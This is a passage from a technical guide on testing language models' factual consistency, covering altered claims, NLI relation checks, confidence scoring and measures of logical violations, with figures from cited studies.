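Most readers would take "Abrahem Lincoln was the sixteenth US president" as a true statement with a spelling mistake. If a model accepts both spellings, that isn't evidence against the claim. Changing "Smith" to "Smyth" is more ambiguous. "Smyth" is also a common surname, so the change could mean a different person or a typing error.

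Training on such examples made the checking program more sensitive to them. Its AUROC rose from 64.0% to 84.8% on altered names and from 88.0% to 91.8% on altered numbers. But the name result depends on treating misspellings as factual errors, so it shows that the program learned to detect misspellings, not that it can recognise false claims.

Replacing one person with another avoids the ambiguity. Xu and colleagues ask for a plausible wrong answer that is close in meaning to the right one, such as Leibniz instead of Newton, since both worked in the same field at the same time. "Leibniz formulated the law of universal gravitation" is a much better test than "Newten formulated the law of universal gravitation".

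Such near misses can change a model's answers. Xu and colleagues selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they showed it several invented answers from other AI systems before asking, all naming the same plausible wrong person or thing, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. A tester should therefore put each altered statement to the model separately, so that a wrong name in one can't affect the answer to the next.

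Many automatic replacements are poor, even with careful instructions. For ReFACT, a language model replaced scientific terms in correct answers, for example changing "your DNA" to "your RNA", and an NLI model filtered out synonyms. Human reviewers then judged whether the results were plausible and false, and only 57% of the replacements in the final batch passed.

A prompt for blind alteration could read: "Replace the person's name in this sentence with the name of a different real person who could plausibly have done the same thing. Do not use another name for the same person, and change nothing else." For a date, the tester could ask for a different year that someone might mistakenly think is correct. These prompts are untested, but they rule out aliases and misspellings.

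### Measuring how much confidence changes

Once the model has scored the claim and its altered copies, the tester needs a way to compare the scores. Feng averages the differences, in a method called counterfactual probing. It uses four kinds of change:

- names, relationships and attributes ("Einstein developed the theory of relativity" becomes "Newton developed the theory of relativity")
- times ("World War II ended in 1945" becomes "World War II ended in 1944")
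- quantities ("The human heart has four chambers" becomes "The human heart has three chambers")
- logic (such as swapping cause and effect)

For a claim with *k* altered statements, the sensitivity is the average absolute difference in confidence:

sensitivity = (1/*k*) Σᵢ |*s*(claim) − *s*(altered statement *i*)|

Feng uses four altered statements per claim. If the claim scores 0.95 and the altered statements score 0.10, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.05, the differences are 0.85, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.90, so the sensitivity is 0.85. If the claim scores 0.60 and the altered statements score 0.55, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.65, the sensitivity is 0.05. Feng takes high sensitivity as a sign of knowledge and low sensitivity as one of possible hallucination.

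The second example is like model C, and low sensitivity is a sensible warning there. But the formula ignores which statement scores higher, so it can give the same result for a true claim with a high score and a false claim with a low one. Suppose a model scores "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" at 0.95 and "The Berlin Wall fell in 1988" at 0.05. If 1989 is the claim and 1988 the altered statement, the sensitivity is |0.95 − 0.05| = 0.90. If 1988 is the claim and 1989 the altered statement, it is |0.05 − 0.95| = 0.90.

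Adding more altered statements changes the score even though the model's knowledge stays the same. If the claim gives the year as 1988 and the altered statements give 1989, 1987, 1986 and 1985, with the last three also scoring 0.05, the average difference falls to 0.225. The claim now looks suspect only because the tester added three more wrong years.

Leaving out the absolute value would fix the first problem, since the difference would be 0.90 in one case and −0.90 in the other. Subtracting the highest score of any altered statement from the claim's score would fix both problems. The claim about 1988 would get −0.90 however many wrong years the tester included. No version of the formula would help with model A, which scores the wrong year above all the others.

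Sensitivity can also be low because both versions are true. A model might correctly give 0.98 to both "France borders Spain" and "France borders Italy". The sensitivity would be zero, so the method would treat a well-known fact as a likely hallucination.

Feng's own examples conflict with the definition. The paper has a table of four claims that the method identified as hallucinations, and their sensitivities are all fairly high:

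| Claim | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| The Nile is the longest river at 7,000 km. | 0.72 |
| The human genome has 30,000 genes. | 0.71 |
| The Berlin Wall fell in 1988. | 0.68 |
| Vaccines directly cause herd immunity. | 0.64 |

In the text, Feng says the method flagged the Nile claim for its "minimal sensitivity" to replacing the Nile with the Amazon, which can't be right if its sensitivity was 0.72. The column may contain hallucination scores, where higher means more suspect, since its values are similar to the average hallucination scores elsewhere in the paper. Either way, the examples don't show that false claims have low sensitivity.

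The published formula also leaves out part of the method. Feng combines sensitivity with the variance in confidence but describes the weighting only as "learned or heuristic", so another researcher couldn't reproduce the method from the paper.

On TruthfulQA, the method had an F1 of 0.816. The best of four other methods, which asks the model repeatedly and checks whether its answers agree, had an F1 of 0.786. The improvement comes entirely from higher precision (0.833 compared with 0.772), since recall was nearly the same (0.800 compared with 0.801). Feng chose the cut-offs to maximise F1 on TruthfulQA, which gave the method an advantage there.

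Feng's reported accuracy of 85% also doesn't match the reported precision and recall. Feng describes the 100 question-answer pairs as balanced between truthful and misleading answers, and with equal numbers of each, the precision and recall would give an accuracy of 82%.

This is weak evidence from a small study by one author. It gives a reason to try comparing a claim with altered copies, but the numbers are too unreliable to show how well the method works or to justify its formula.

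### How far to move a value

The size of a change determines what a rejection shows about a model's knowledge. A model can reject "The Berlin Wall fell in 1950" using only the fact that East Germany built the Wall in 1961, but it needs more precise knowledge to reject 1987. Similarly, it can reject "Mount Everest is 848 metres tall" using only the fact that Everest is a very high mountain, but it needs a good idea of the height to reject 8,348 metres.

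A changed number has to differ from the original by more than rounding could explain, and by more than reliable sources disagree. Published lengths of the Nile, for example, differ by more than 100 km, so a model could reasonably accept both 6,650 and 6,700 km.

A tester can change a number by several different amounts. For the claim that Everest is 8,848 metres high, the altered heights could be 8,748, 8,348 and 6,000 metres. If the model's confidence drops sharply at 8,748 metres, the model probably associates the mountain with a precise height. If it drops only at 6,000 metres, the model has a rough idea of the height, and its acceptance of 8,848 metres shows little more than that it finds the figure plausible.

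In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested which changes to numbers models notice. They took 260 true and 604 false claims from fact-checking websites, altered the numbers with a program and checked the altered claims by hand. The models saw evidence along with each claim, unlike in a consistency test. This evidence usually included the correct number, so the results show how well models compare numbers rather than how well they remember them.

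The researchers altered true claims so that the evidence no longer supported them. The table shows four of the eight models in their main results, tested without worked examples in the prompt. The first row gives the share of unaltered true claims that each model accepted, and the other rows give the share of altered claims that it rejected.

| Change | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
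|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accepted) | 87% | 80% | 76% | 83% |
| Different number in words ("12" to "fifteen") | 69% | 73% | 86% | 84% |
| Wrong approximation ("1,025 dollars" to "about 1200 dollars") | 88% | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Wrong range ("25 percent" to "between 30 and 40 percent") | 82% | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| Random number with as many digits ("100,000" to "423,823") | 91% | 91% | 89% | 97% |
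| Minus sign ("4%" to "-4%") | 63% | 47% | 33% | 55% |
| Hidden digits ("100,000" to "######") | 11% | 19% | 20% | 26% |

The rejection rates mean little without the first row, because a model that called every claim false would reject all the true claims as well as all the altered ones. GPT-5, for example, was better than Llama at detecting most of the false numbers, but it also rejected more of the true claims.

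The results fit the idea that small changes are harder to notice, but they don't prove it. Llama rejected 91% of the random numbers but only 69% of those written in words. According to the paper's appendix, the program raised the numbers written in words by 10%, which is usually a much smaller change than a random replacement. But it also spelled them out, and the model may have had more trouble comparing words with digits than comparing two similar numbers. The paper's opening example of this kind of change also raises the number by far more than 10%, from 5,000,000 dollars to fifty million.

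The two changes that models missed most often, hiding a number's digits and adding a minus sign, are poor examples to follow when writing altered statements. "The company earned ###### dollars" doesn't give a wrong figure, so it doesn't contradict the evidence, although Aarnes and Setty label it false. In the reasoning they examined, models often filled in the missing number from the evidence. Models also tended to treat a minus sign as a misplaced hyphen, which is a sensible reading of "-4%" in a sentence about growth. According to the paper's abstract, accuracy fell by up to 62% even for leading commercial models. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell further, from 85% on the unaltered claims to 11%. Those falls come from hidden digits, so they aren't good evidence of how much accuracy falls when a claim gives a wrong number.

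Aarnes and Setty also made changes that should have left true claims true. When they replaced exact numbers with ranges that contained them, GPT-4o accepted only 55% of the claims, down from 80%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 44%, down from 83%. GPT-5's acceptance rate fell by less than three percentage points. Some models evidently reject true claims when only the form of a number changes.

Formatting can also affect a checking program's score. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi give an example in which removing the comma from "2,000 ft" lowered an earlier program's score for a correct claim from 0.98 to 0.02.

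A tester who changes the form of a number should also include a statement in the same form that still agrees with the claim. For example, if the altered statement gives a wrong range, the second statement would give a range that contains the claimed value. A model that rejects both may be reacting to the use of a range. It is simpler to keep the form and change only the value, such as from 1988 to 1987.

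Instructions also affect how large a difference a model tolerates. In one case, the claim gave $330,000 and the evidence $300,000. The model treated the difference as minor at first, but as significant after Aarnes and Setty added examples of altered claims to the prompt. The examples raised the share of claims with hidden digits that Qwen3-32B rejected from 16% to 68%. But they also made some models too strict. The version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering accepted 63% of unaltered true claims, down from 72%.

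In a consistency test, the tester should specify the precision in the statement. "Mount Everest is 8,850 metres tall, to the nearest 10 metres" leaves less room for interpretation than "Mount Everest is 8,848 metres tall". Every altered copy must also include "to the nearest 10 metres", so that only the height changes.

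## Checking that a generated statement has the intended relation to the claim

A consistent model can look inconsistent if a test statement doesn't relate to the claim in the way the tester assumes. In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, the altered copy "The Eiffel Tower is in France" follows from the claim that the tower is in Paris. Suppose the model scores the claim at 0.95 and this copy is the only test statement. With its published settings, BTProp gives the claim a probability of 76% if the NLI model labels the copy correctly, but 45% if it mislabels the copy as a contradiction.

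Unless a fixed rule guarantees that a generated statement has the intended relation to the claim, that relation needs to be checked before the model's answer to the statement counts for or against the claim.

### Running NLI in both directions

Each premise or altered copy has two NLI labels, one for each order of the texts. The table shows how Hou and colleagues turn the two labels into a relation.

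| Label with the claim first | Label with the statement first | BTProp treats the statement as |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | entailment | an equivalence |
| entailment | neutral | a consequence |
| neutral | entailment | a strict supporting premise |
| contradiction in at least one order | any label in the other order | a contradicting statement |
| neutral | neutral | unrelated, and discards it |

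BTProp skips this check for the parts of a split sentence, which it assumes are together equivalent to the whole.

A perfect NLI model would label four statements from the earlier examples as follows:

| Claim | Test statement | Claim first | Statement first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Berlin Wall fell in 1988. | The Berlin Wall fell before 1989. | entailment | neutral | consequence |
| The Berlin Wall fell in 1988. | The Berlin Wall fell in November 1988. | neutral | entailment | supporting premise |
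| The Berlin Wall fell in 1988. | The Berlin Wall fell in 1987. | contradiction | contradiction | contradicting statement |
| Water boils at a lower temperature at higher altitude. | Air pressure falls as altitude increases. | neutral | neutral | discarded |

If a claim contradicts a statement, the statement also contradicts the claim. So if an NLI model finds a contradiction in one order but not in the other, at least one of its labels is wrong. BTProp still counts such pairs as contradictions. A more cautious tester could discard them or have a person read them.

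### Sensible reasons that the check discards

BTProp would discard the premise about air pressure because it is only a loose reason, and it can discard most reasons for an abstract claim in the same way. One worked example in the BTProp prompts pairs the claim that historical literacy enhances a society's ability to make informed decisions with the premise that historical literacy fosters critical thinking. The premise doesn't guarantee the claim, because critical thinkers can still lack the information needed for a good decision. The claim doesn't guarantee the premise either, since history might help mainly by supplying precedents.

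Another premise in the same example is that understanding history enables citizens to make decisions that consider past outcomes. This premise nearly restates the claim, so an NLI model is more likely to label it as entailment. The check can therefore favour premises that repeat the claim over independent reasons, from which the tester would learn more.

If no premise passes the check, BTProp has only the claim's own score, sorted into one of five bands. This may partly explain why premises alone did worse than a direct question in the BTProp experiments. Hou and colleagues don't report how many premises the check discarded, which NLI model they used or how accurate it was.

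A lenient NLI model would keep the premise about critical thinking, but BTProp would then treat it as sufficient for the claim, so if the claim were false, the premise would have to be false too. Standard NLI has no label for reasons that make a claim more likely without guaranteeing it, so a tester who wants to keep such reasons would need to add one.

A neutral label is also not evidence against a statement. *Beyond Questions* (2026) uses an NLI judge to assess facts stated by 20 models. It attributes the contradiction labels to the models' errors and the neutral labels to limitations of the benchmark.

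### Evidence that the relations matter

Jung and colleagues tested two ways of finding the relations in maieutic prompting. One compares how likely GPT-3 is to write an explanation after "True, because" and after "False, because". If the probabilities for "air pressure falls with altitude" were 0.03 and 0.01, the explanation would support "true" with a weight of 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. The other uses a small NLI model.

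The method judged 65.6% of the 402 Com2Sense statements correctly when it used GPT-3's probabilities and 72.5% when it used the NLI model, a gain of about 28 statements. Some of this gain may come from having more relations rather than more accurate ones. GPT-3's probabilities relate an explanation only to the statement it explains, whereas the NLI model compares every pair in the tree, including explanations for opposite answers.

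The NLI model was a version of RoBERTa, a small language model, trained on MNLI, a collection of labelled sentence pairs. It labelled 90.2% of the MNLI pairs set aside for evaluation correctly. A full tree contains the claim and 18 explanations, or 342 ordered pairs, so at the same error rate about 34 labels would be wrong. The solver can still work with some wrong labels because it searches for the best overall fit. But Jung and colleagues got worse results when they weighted each label by the probability the NLI model gave it, which suggests that these probabilities were a poor indicator of which labels were wrong.

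The error rate on explanations written by a language model could also be much higher than on MNLI. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) describes how trained NLI models keep much of their accuracy on familiar benchmarks after researchers remove all the nouns or shuffle the words. A model can't work out whether one sentence implies another if the nouns are missing, so it must be using other patterns in the data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that this robustness is more informative about the benchmark than about the model.

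### Common errors in NLI labels

Finding a relation between unrelated texts is an especially harmful error. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) used a small NLI model to compare scientific claims with retrieved evidence. Of the 1,025 claims that should have been labeled "not enough evidence", the system labeled 447 "support" and 531 "contradict".

Most of these errors occurred because the system compared only the NLI model's entailment and contradiction probabilities, so a high neutral probability alone could not lead to "not enough evidence". For one claim, the neutral probability was 97%, but the system answered "support" because entailment was slightly more probable than contradiction. The neutral probability was above 90% for 61.5% of the wrongly judged claims. A tester should therefore compare all three probabilities, since BTProp can discard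 a statement only if "neutral" is a possible result.

NLI models can also label two texts as contradictory when they are about different subjects. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) paired claims with sentences from unrelated Wikipedia pages and found that an NLI model labelled far more of the pairs as contradiction than as entailment. Altered copies keep most of the claim's wording, so this is mainly a risk for premises that introduce a new subject.

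Checkers often mistake a number written in a different form for a different number. In *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2026), a language model that compared statements with clinical texts had an F1 of 0.91 on statements with contradictory numbers but only 0.54 on statements that expressed a number differently. In the experiments by Aarnes and Setty, rounding a number and adding "about" reduced the share of true claims accepted by Gemini 2.5 Flash from 83% to 61%, and by GPT-4o from 80% to 69%. Spelling the numbers out in words changed both shares by less than three percentage points.

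Telling the checker how much rounding to allow can help. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 often labeled a claim false just because a number was rounded, so the researchers changed the prompt to permit small differences.

There is less evidence on dates. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) found that language models handle years better than months or days, but it tested the models' recall, not their ability to compare two sentences. If an altered copy differs from the claim only in a full date or an exact number, a simple program can compare the two values without NLI.

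**Negation.** NLI models can learn to handle "not" in familiar kinds of sentence. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), RoBERTa-large scored between 97.5% and 100% on six tests of negation after training on examples from the same benchmark. Language models have improved but can still fail on some patterns. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the strongest models generally handled negation well, but that GPT-4o models given no worked examples did no better than chance on three types of inference involving negation.

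Some inferences depend on facts or distinctions that an NLI model can miss. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found that an NLI model treated accusations as facts and expected events as having happened. It also sometimes flagged a contradiction in sentences with "even though". A June 2026 review, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, concludes that models still perform well below people on inferences that need world knowledge, although some of its evidence comes from old models such as Llama 2.

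The right label is sometimes debatable. *MERGE* (2025) found 30 problems that every NLI model it tested got wrong, and people had disagreed considerably about two-thirds of them. In one, a man and a woman sign copies of books, and the question is whether they sign "their latest novel". Three of five people chose entailment, presumably because people usually sign books they wrote, but the text doesn't show that the book is their latest.

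A tester can avoid some of these problems by adding the missing fact to the first text and asking the model about that fact too. If the pair is "Kyoto is in Kansai" and "Kyoto is in Japan", for example, the missing fact is "Kansai is in Japan".

### Using a language model as the checker

A large language model has more background knowledge than a small NLI model, but this can be a disadvantage. *InteGround* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether both kinds of model could tell if several pieces of evidence supported a conclusion. In some cases, part of the evidence was left out, so the right answer was no. The table gives the share of correct answers for science facts and for claims from Wikipedia. Guessing would score 50%.

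| Checker | Science: complete | Science: incomplete | Wikipedia: complete | Wikipedia: incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model (xxlarge) | 76.8% | 83.5% | 45.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 34.4% | 68.4% | 85.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 67.9% | 44.2% | 97.2% |

The NLI model missed more of the valid conclusions, while GPT-4o more often accepted a conclusion when part of the evidence was missing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to language models filling the gaps from their own knowledge. For the water claim, a checker like GPT-4o might use its own knowledge of how pressure affects boiling to accept that falling air pressure guarantees a lower boiling point, and so label a loose reason as a strict one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved more like the NLI model, so the problem varies between language models and may differ in newer ones.

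Telling the checker to use only the given text may not be enough. Cheng and colleagues found that more complex prompts sometimes helped but didn't consistently do better than a simple one. The model under test is also a poor choice of checker, because a fact it has learned wrongly could distort both its judgment of the relation and its answer to the test statement.

Asking a language model for the label several times may not reveal its mistakes. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) tested how well models weigh clinical evidence. The models averaged 24% accuracy, although they scored at least 95% on questions about the medical knowledge involved. In 90% of cases, they gave the same label across repeated runs and different prompts.

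Small NLI models remain in use partly because they take little compute to run. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses one with about 5% as many parameters as the language model that extracts its claims. A tester with enough compute to run both a small NLI model and a language model could keep only the statements on which they agree. This should leave fewer statements with the wrong relation to the claim, but it would also discard more good ones.

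### Comparing a statement with its negation

Maieutic prompting also requires the model to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation, which Jung and colleagues call logical integrity. They create the negation by adding a phrase such as "It is wrong to say that" or by asking a model to negate the sentence. The check should catch cases like GPT-3's answer of "true" to both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero".

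The negation check tests the model's answers, not the statement's relation to the claim. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" would pass with almost any model, but it has no bearing on a claim about the boiling point of water. "Air pressure falls with altitude" could fail with a weak model, though its relation to the water claim doesn't depend on the model. A tester therefore needs to check the relation separately, whatever the result.

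As with other kinds of consistency, passing doesn't show that the model is right, nor does it show that the model is confident. Scores of 0.55 for a statement and 0.45 for its negation pass because they fall on opposite sides of 0.5. Scores of 0.95 and 0.60 fail because both are above 0.5, even though the statement scores much higher than its negation.

### Having people check the statements

Six specialists judged whether the accepted explanations from maieutic prompting were grammatical, relevant, factual and helpful. They counted an explanation as helpful if it led explicitly to the correct answer. For each quality, they recorded whether all, some or none of the explanations for a question had it.

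The specialists' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.64. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so they disagreed 36% as much as random ratings would have. They judged over 99% of the explanations grammatical and most of them relevant.

The specialists rated explanations lower for helpfulness than for factuality, which showed that an explanation can be true without supporting the right conclusion. But these ratings don't give an error rate for the NLI model, because the specialists compared explanations with the correct answer, not with the relations the NLI model had found, and they didn't rate the explanations the method had rejected.

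Xu and colleagues used a longer process to build a dataset of 2,000 facts, each with an average of about 7.8 related questions, which they call neighbours. The facts come from three existing question sets and cover science, arts and culture, social sciences and sport, with 500 in each field. The researchers prepared and checked the questions in six steps:

1. A model rewrote each original question to remove ambiguity and fix any dates. They kept it only if the model's confidence that the original answer still held was above 0.7.
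2. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote nine neighbours: three yes-or-no questions about attributes of the correct answer, three about its consequences and three multiple-choice questions.
3. A model rejected neighbours that were unclear, needed outside context or merely reworded the original question.
4. Another model instance answered each neighbour without seeing the reasoning behind it. The neighbour survived only if this answer matched the expected one.
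5. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the surviving neighbours using Google Search.
6. Three experts independently judged whether each neighbour had a definite answer, had a strong connection to the subject and sounded natural. At least two had to approve it.

Steps 4 and 5 check whether the expected answer is right, not whether the statement is logically related to the claim. One original question is where the Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad began, and the answer is Belfast, Maine. One of its neighbours is whether Belfast is on the coast of Maine. It is, but this neither follows from the claim about the railroad nor supports it, so BTProp should discard the corresponding statement.

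Such neighbours can measure a model's knowledge of a subject, but a wrong answer to one doesn't make the model's answers inconsistent. Step 4 may also remove obscure facts outside the answering model's knowledge. The process description doesn't include how many neighbours each step removed, so it's unclear which steps were worth the effort.

### Auditing a sample

Published error rates were measured on other texts, so a tester should measure the checker's errors on statements from their own test. The procedure below is a suggestion that combines parts of the methods above.

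Three quick tests of the checker need no human labels. It should label a claim paired with itself as equivalent, a claim paired with its negation ("It is not true that" plus the claim) as a contradiction, and two claims about unrelated subjects as neutral in both directions. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports a few cases in which a language model failed even the first test, labelling two identical statements neutral on the grounds that there was nothing to infer.

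For the audit itself:

1. Draw 200 pairs of claims and test statements at random, before the checker discards any. Use separate samples for premises and altered statements, because their errors are likely to differ.
2. Have two people label each pair in both directions without seeing the checker's labels or the model's answers. Have a third person settle disagreements.
3. Convert the human labels into relations using BTProp's table, and compare them with the checker's results.

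With 200 pairs and an error rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points. It is about six points with 100 pairs and three with 400.

The tester should also report how often the people agreed. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), people checking a language-model judge agreed on 90% of labels, and 397 pairs had a clear majority label. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first, with a weighted kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement). Agreement between two models can't replace the human labels, since both models may make the same mistakes.

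Suppose an audit of 200 pairs gives these invented results, with equivalences, consequences and supporting premises grouped as "entailment":

| Human label | Checker: entailment | Checker: contradiction | Checker: discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 56 | 4 | 10 | 70 |
| Contradiction | 2 | 54 | 4 | 60 |
| Neither | 14 | 7 | 49 | 70 |

The tester can calculate four error rates from the table:

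- **Reversals:** The checker confused entailment with contradiction in (4 + 2) / 130 = 4.6% of the related pairs.
- **False relations:** It found a relation in (14 + 7) / 70 = 30% of the unrelated pairs.
- **Wrong discards:** It discarded (10 + 4) / 130 = 10.8% of the related pairs.
- **Errors among the statements kept:** It kept 137 statements and gave 27 of them the wrong label, or 19.7%.

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports the first two kinds of error for its own checker as the critical error rate and the false activation rate. BTProp also needs the direction of each entailment. If the checker confused consequences with supporting premises in 5 of the 56 pairs, the errors among the statements kept would rise to 32 of 137, or 23.4%.

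Of the 65 pairs in the column of supposed contradictions, 11 aren't contradictions, so a perfectly consistent model could affirm both statements in each of those 11 and appear inconsistent on 11 / 65 = 17% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% range for this rate is roughly 10% to 28%, so the tester couldn't treat an observed inconsistency rate of 20% as evidence against the model.

If a tester changes the checker or its prompt after seeing these errors, the changes may fit the first sample better than the rest of the statements. The tester should therefore label a new sample and report the error rates from that one.

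## Asking about each statement and combining the answers

Once the claim is clear and the test statements are checked, the tester can ask the model about each statement. The answers will often conflict. The way the tester obtained the scores partly determines how serious a conflict is and what it implies about the claim.

### Getting the scores

The tester can score a statement from the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False", ask the model to state a probability, or ask repeatedly and count the answers. To count, the tester can put "True or False? The Berlin Wall fell in 1988" to the model many times and take the share of "True" answers, or repeatedly ask what year the Wall fell and take the share of answers that give 1988. The open question is safer with a model that tends to answer "True" whatever the statement.

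*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* compared open questions with the other two methods. Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, answered 1,500 SimpleQA questions 16 times each. The share of matching answers predicted which answers were correct with an AUROC of 82.5%. The other two methods scored 55.9% and 59.6%, because the model's reported confidence was near certainty whether its answer was right or wrong.

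Other comparisons have had different results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews earlier studies that disagree about whether stated or token probabilities are better, and shows that the result can depend on the measure used, even for the same answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred what a model believed from a large number of its responses, then checked how much of that a single stated probability could replace. The single probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance for the best models, but was a much worse summary for weak ones.

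With a strong model, one stated probability may be enough, but the tester should first check that the scores vary. If nearly every statement gets 0.99, the open question is the better choice, though it needs many sampled answers. When the model gives a particular answer half the time, a share based on 16 samples has a standard error of 0.125, so a difference of 0.1 between two statements could easily be chance.

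A tester needs to score the claim and all its test statements with the same method. When Li and colleagues read Qwen3.8-27B's scores from its first token, the sum of the scores for a statement and its negation averaged 0.264 below 1. When the model wrote out its probabilities, the sum averaged 0.054 above 1. A tester who took the claim's score from the first token and the negation's score from the written answer could find an inconsistency that came only from mixing the two methods.

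Written probabilities are coarse. In the same experiment, 70.1% of the 960 written answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. Token scores can be based on a small share of the model's probability, and rescaling "True" and "False" to add up to one hides how much went to other words. For questions of the form "Is it true that the label is either X or Y?", Qwen3.8-27B put less than 0.8 of its probability on "yes" and "no" combined in 29.8% of cases.

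### Context and wording

The tester should use a new conversation for each test statement, because a model that has seen one may judge the next differently. Only one of these studies checked for this directly, and it found no such effect. Li and colleagues sent Jev ten related questions in a single request, and its answers differed from those to separate requests by 0.0116 on average, about the same as the 0.0118 difference when an identical request was repeated. But Jev returns probabilities and doesn't write a conversation, so this is weak evidence about chatbots, and Xu and colleagues found that invented answers in the prompt had a large effect on Qwen3-30B.

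The instructions given with a statement also matter. Hou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 "True or False?" followed by the statement. Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes refused to judge and asked for more context, so they gave it a longer prompt that told it to treat a statement as false if checking it would require external information. Llama then answered every time, but a low score from it can mean either that it judged the statement false or that it lacked the information to judge.

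A small change in wording can shift a score even when the meaning stays the same. In the questions Li and colleagues asked, exactly one of three labels applied, so "The label is not X" and "The label is either Y or Z" were equivalent. Jev's scores for the two versions differed by 0.060 on average, and Qwen3.8-27B's by 0.106. Jev's scores for a label and its negation should have added up to 1, and their sum was off by about as much, 0.064 on average. Li and colleagues accept that part of what they measured may be sensitivity to wording instead of faulty logic.

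Asking the model to reason first may not help. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct made its confidence more consistent on two-step questions but barely changed how much its confidence depended on wording.

A tester can check how much phrasing affects the scores by asking about the claim in two or three equivalent wordings. If those scores differ by 0.1, a conflict of 0.1 with a test statement is too small to count as evidence.

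### Measuring a conflict directly

The simplest measures come from the inequalities in the first section. A claim can't be more probable than its consequence, so the violation is the amount by which its score is higher:

violation = max(0, *s*(claim) − *s*(consequence))

A claim and a contradicting statement can't both be true, so the violation is the amount by which their scores exceed 1 in total:

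violation = max(0, *s*(claim) + *s*(contradicting statement) − 1)

If a model gives a probability of 0.7 to "The Berlin Wall fell in 1988" and 0.5 to "The Berlin Wall fell before 1989", the violation is 0.2, because the first statement implies the second and so can't be more probable. If it instead gives 0.95 to "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", the violation is 0.65, because the statements about 1988 and 1989 can't both be true and their probabilities should add up to at most 1. Both violations can be calculated without knowing when the Wall fell.

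Li and colleagues report recent figures for several checks of this kind. The consequences they used were statements such as "the label is not entailment", which follows from "the label is neutral". The figures for Qwen3.8-27B are based on its first-token scores.

| Check | If consistent | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores for three labels, one of which applies | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
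| Average violation for a consequence | 0 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| Consequences violated by more than 0.05 | 0% | 8.4% | 14.5% |
| Average gap between yes-or-no and multiple-choice scores | 0 | 0.091 | 0.131 |

Both models are inconsistent, but Jev tends towards yes and Qwen3.8-27B towards no. Jev gave single labels an average score of 0.380, although each was true a third of the time, and its three scores added up to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. A total slightly above 1 is therefore normal for Jev and is little evidence about any one claim. Qwen3.8-27B would often pass the test for contradicting statements because its scores tend to be low and the test only requires the sum not to exceed 1. A fairer test would compare the violation for a claim with the model's average violation on other claims.

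Violations are also a sign of uncertainty in Jev, but apparently not in Qwen3.8-27B. The sum of Jev's scores for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.142 when Jev was uncertain about the label and by only 0.018 when it was most confident. For Qwen3.8-27B, the difference was 0.27 to 0.33 regardless of confidence.

The check for contradicting statements is the hardest to pass by accident. A model that gives every statement a score of 0.99 passes the checks for consequences, supporting premises and equivalent statements, because all the scores are equal. It fails only the check for contradictions, where the two scores should add up to at most 1 but add up to 1.98.

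The results in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* fit this pattern. One check compared two-step questions, such as "In what year did the author of *War and Peace* die?", with the second step alone, "In what year did Leo Tolstoy die?" A model should be at least as confident about the second step. Scores based on near-certain "True" probabilities or stated probabilities broke this rule for as few as 4.9% of the questions, compared with 31% for scores based on repeated answers, though some of the 31% may be sampling noise. But the "True" probabilities did poorly when the model judged its own different answers to the same question. Only one of those answers could be right, so the probabilities should have summed to 1, but they missed that total by 4.1 on average because the model was nearly certain of about five answers.

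A tester can express the total conflict among more than two statements as a sum of money, as with the two $1 tickets in the first section. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a claim and 0.4 to its consequence, a bettor trading at those prices can sell a $1 ticket on the claim for 60 cents and buy one on the consequence for 40 cents. The bettor is guaranteed a profit of at least 20 cents, because the second ticket pays whenever the first does. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

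*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns and used linear programming to find the largest guaranteed profit from betting against each set of answers. The models were more inconsistent when the events had richer logical relations, and adding test statements creates such relations. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make the inconsistency about ten times as large, so a tester should leave such details out.

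None of these measures shows which score is wrong, and a model can satisfy them even if its scores carry no information about which claims are true. For example, a model that gave 1/3 to each single label and 2/3 to each negation would pass all of Li and colleagues' checks.

### Choosing the labels that fit best

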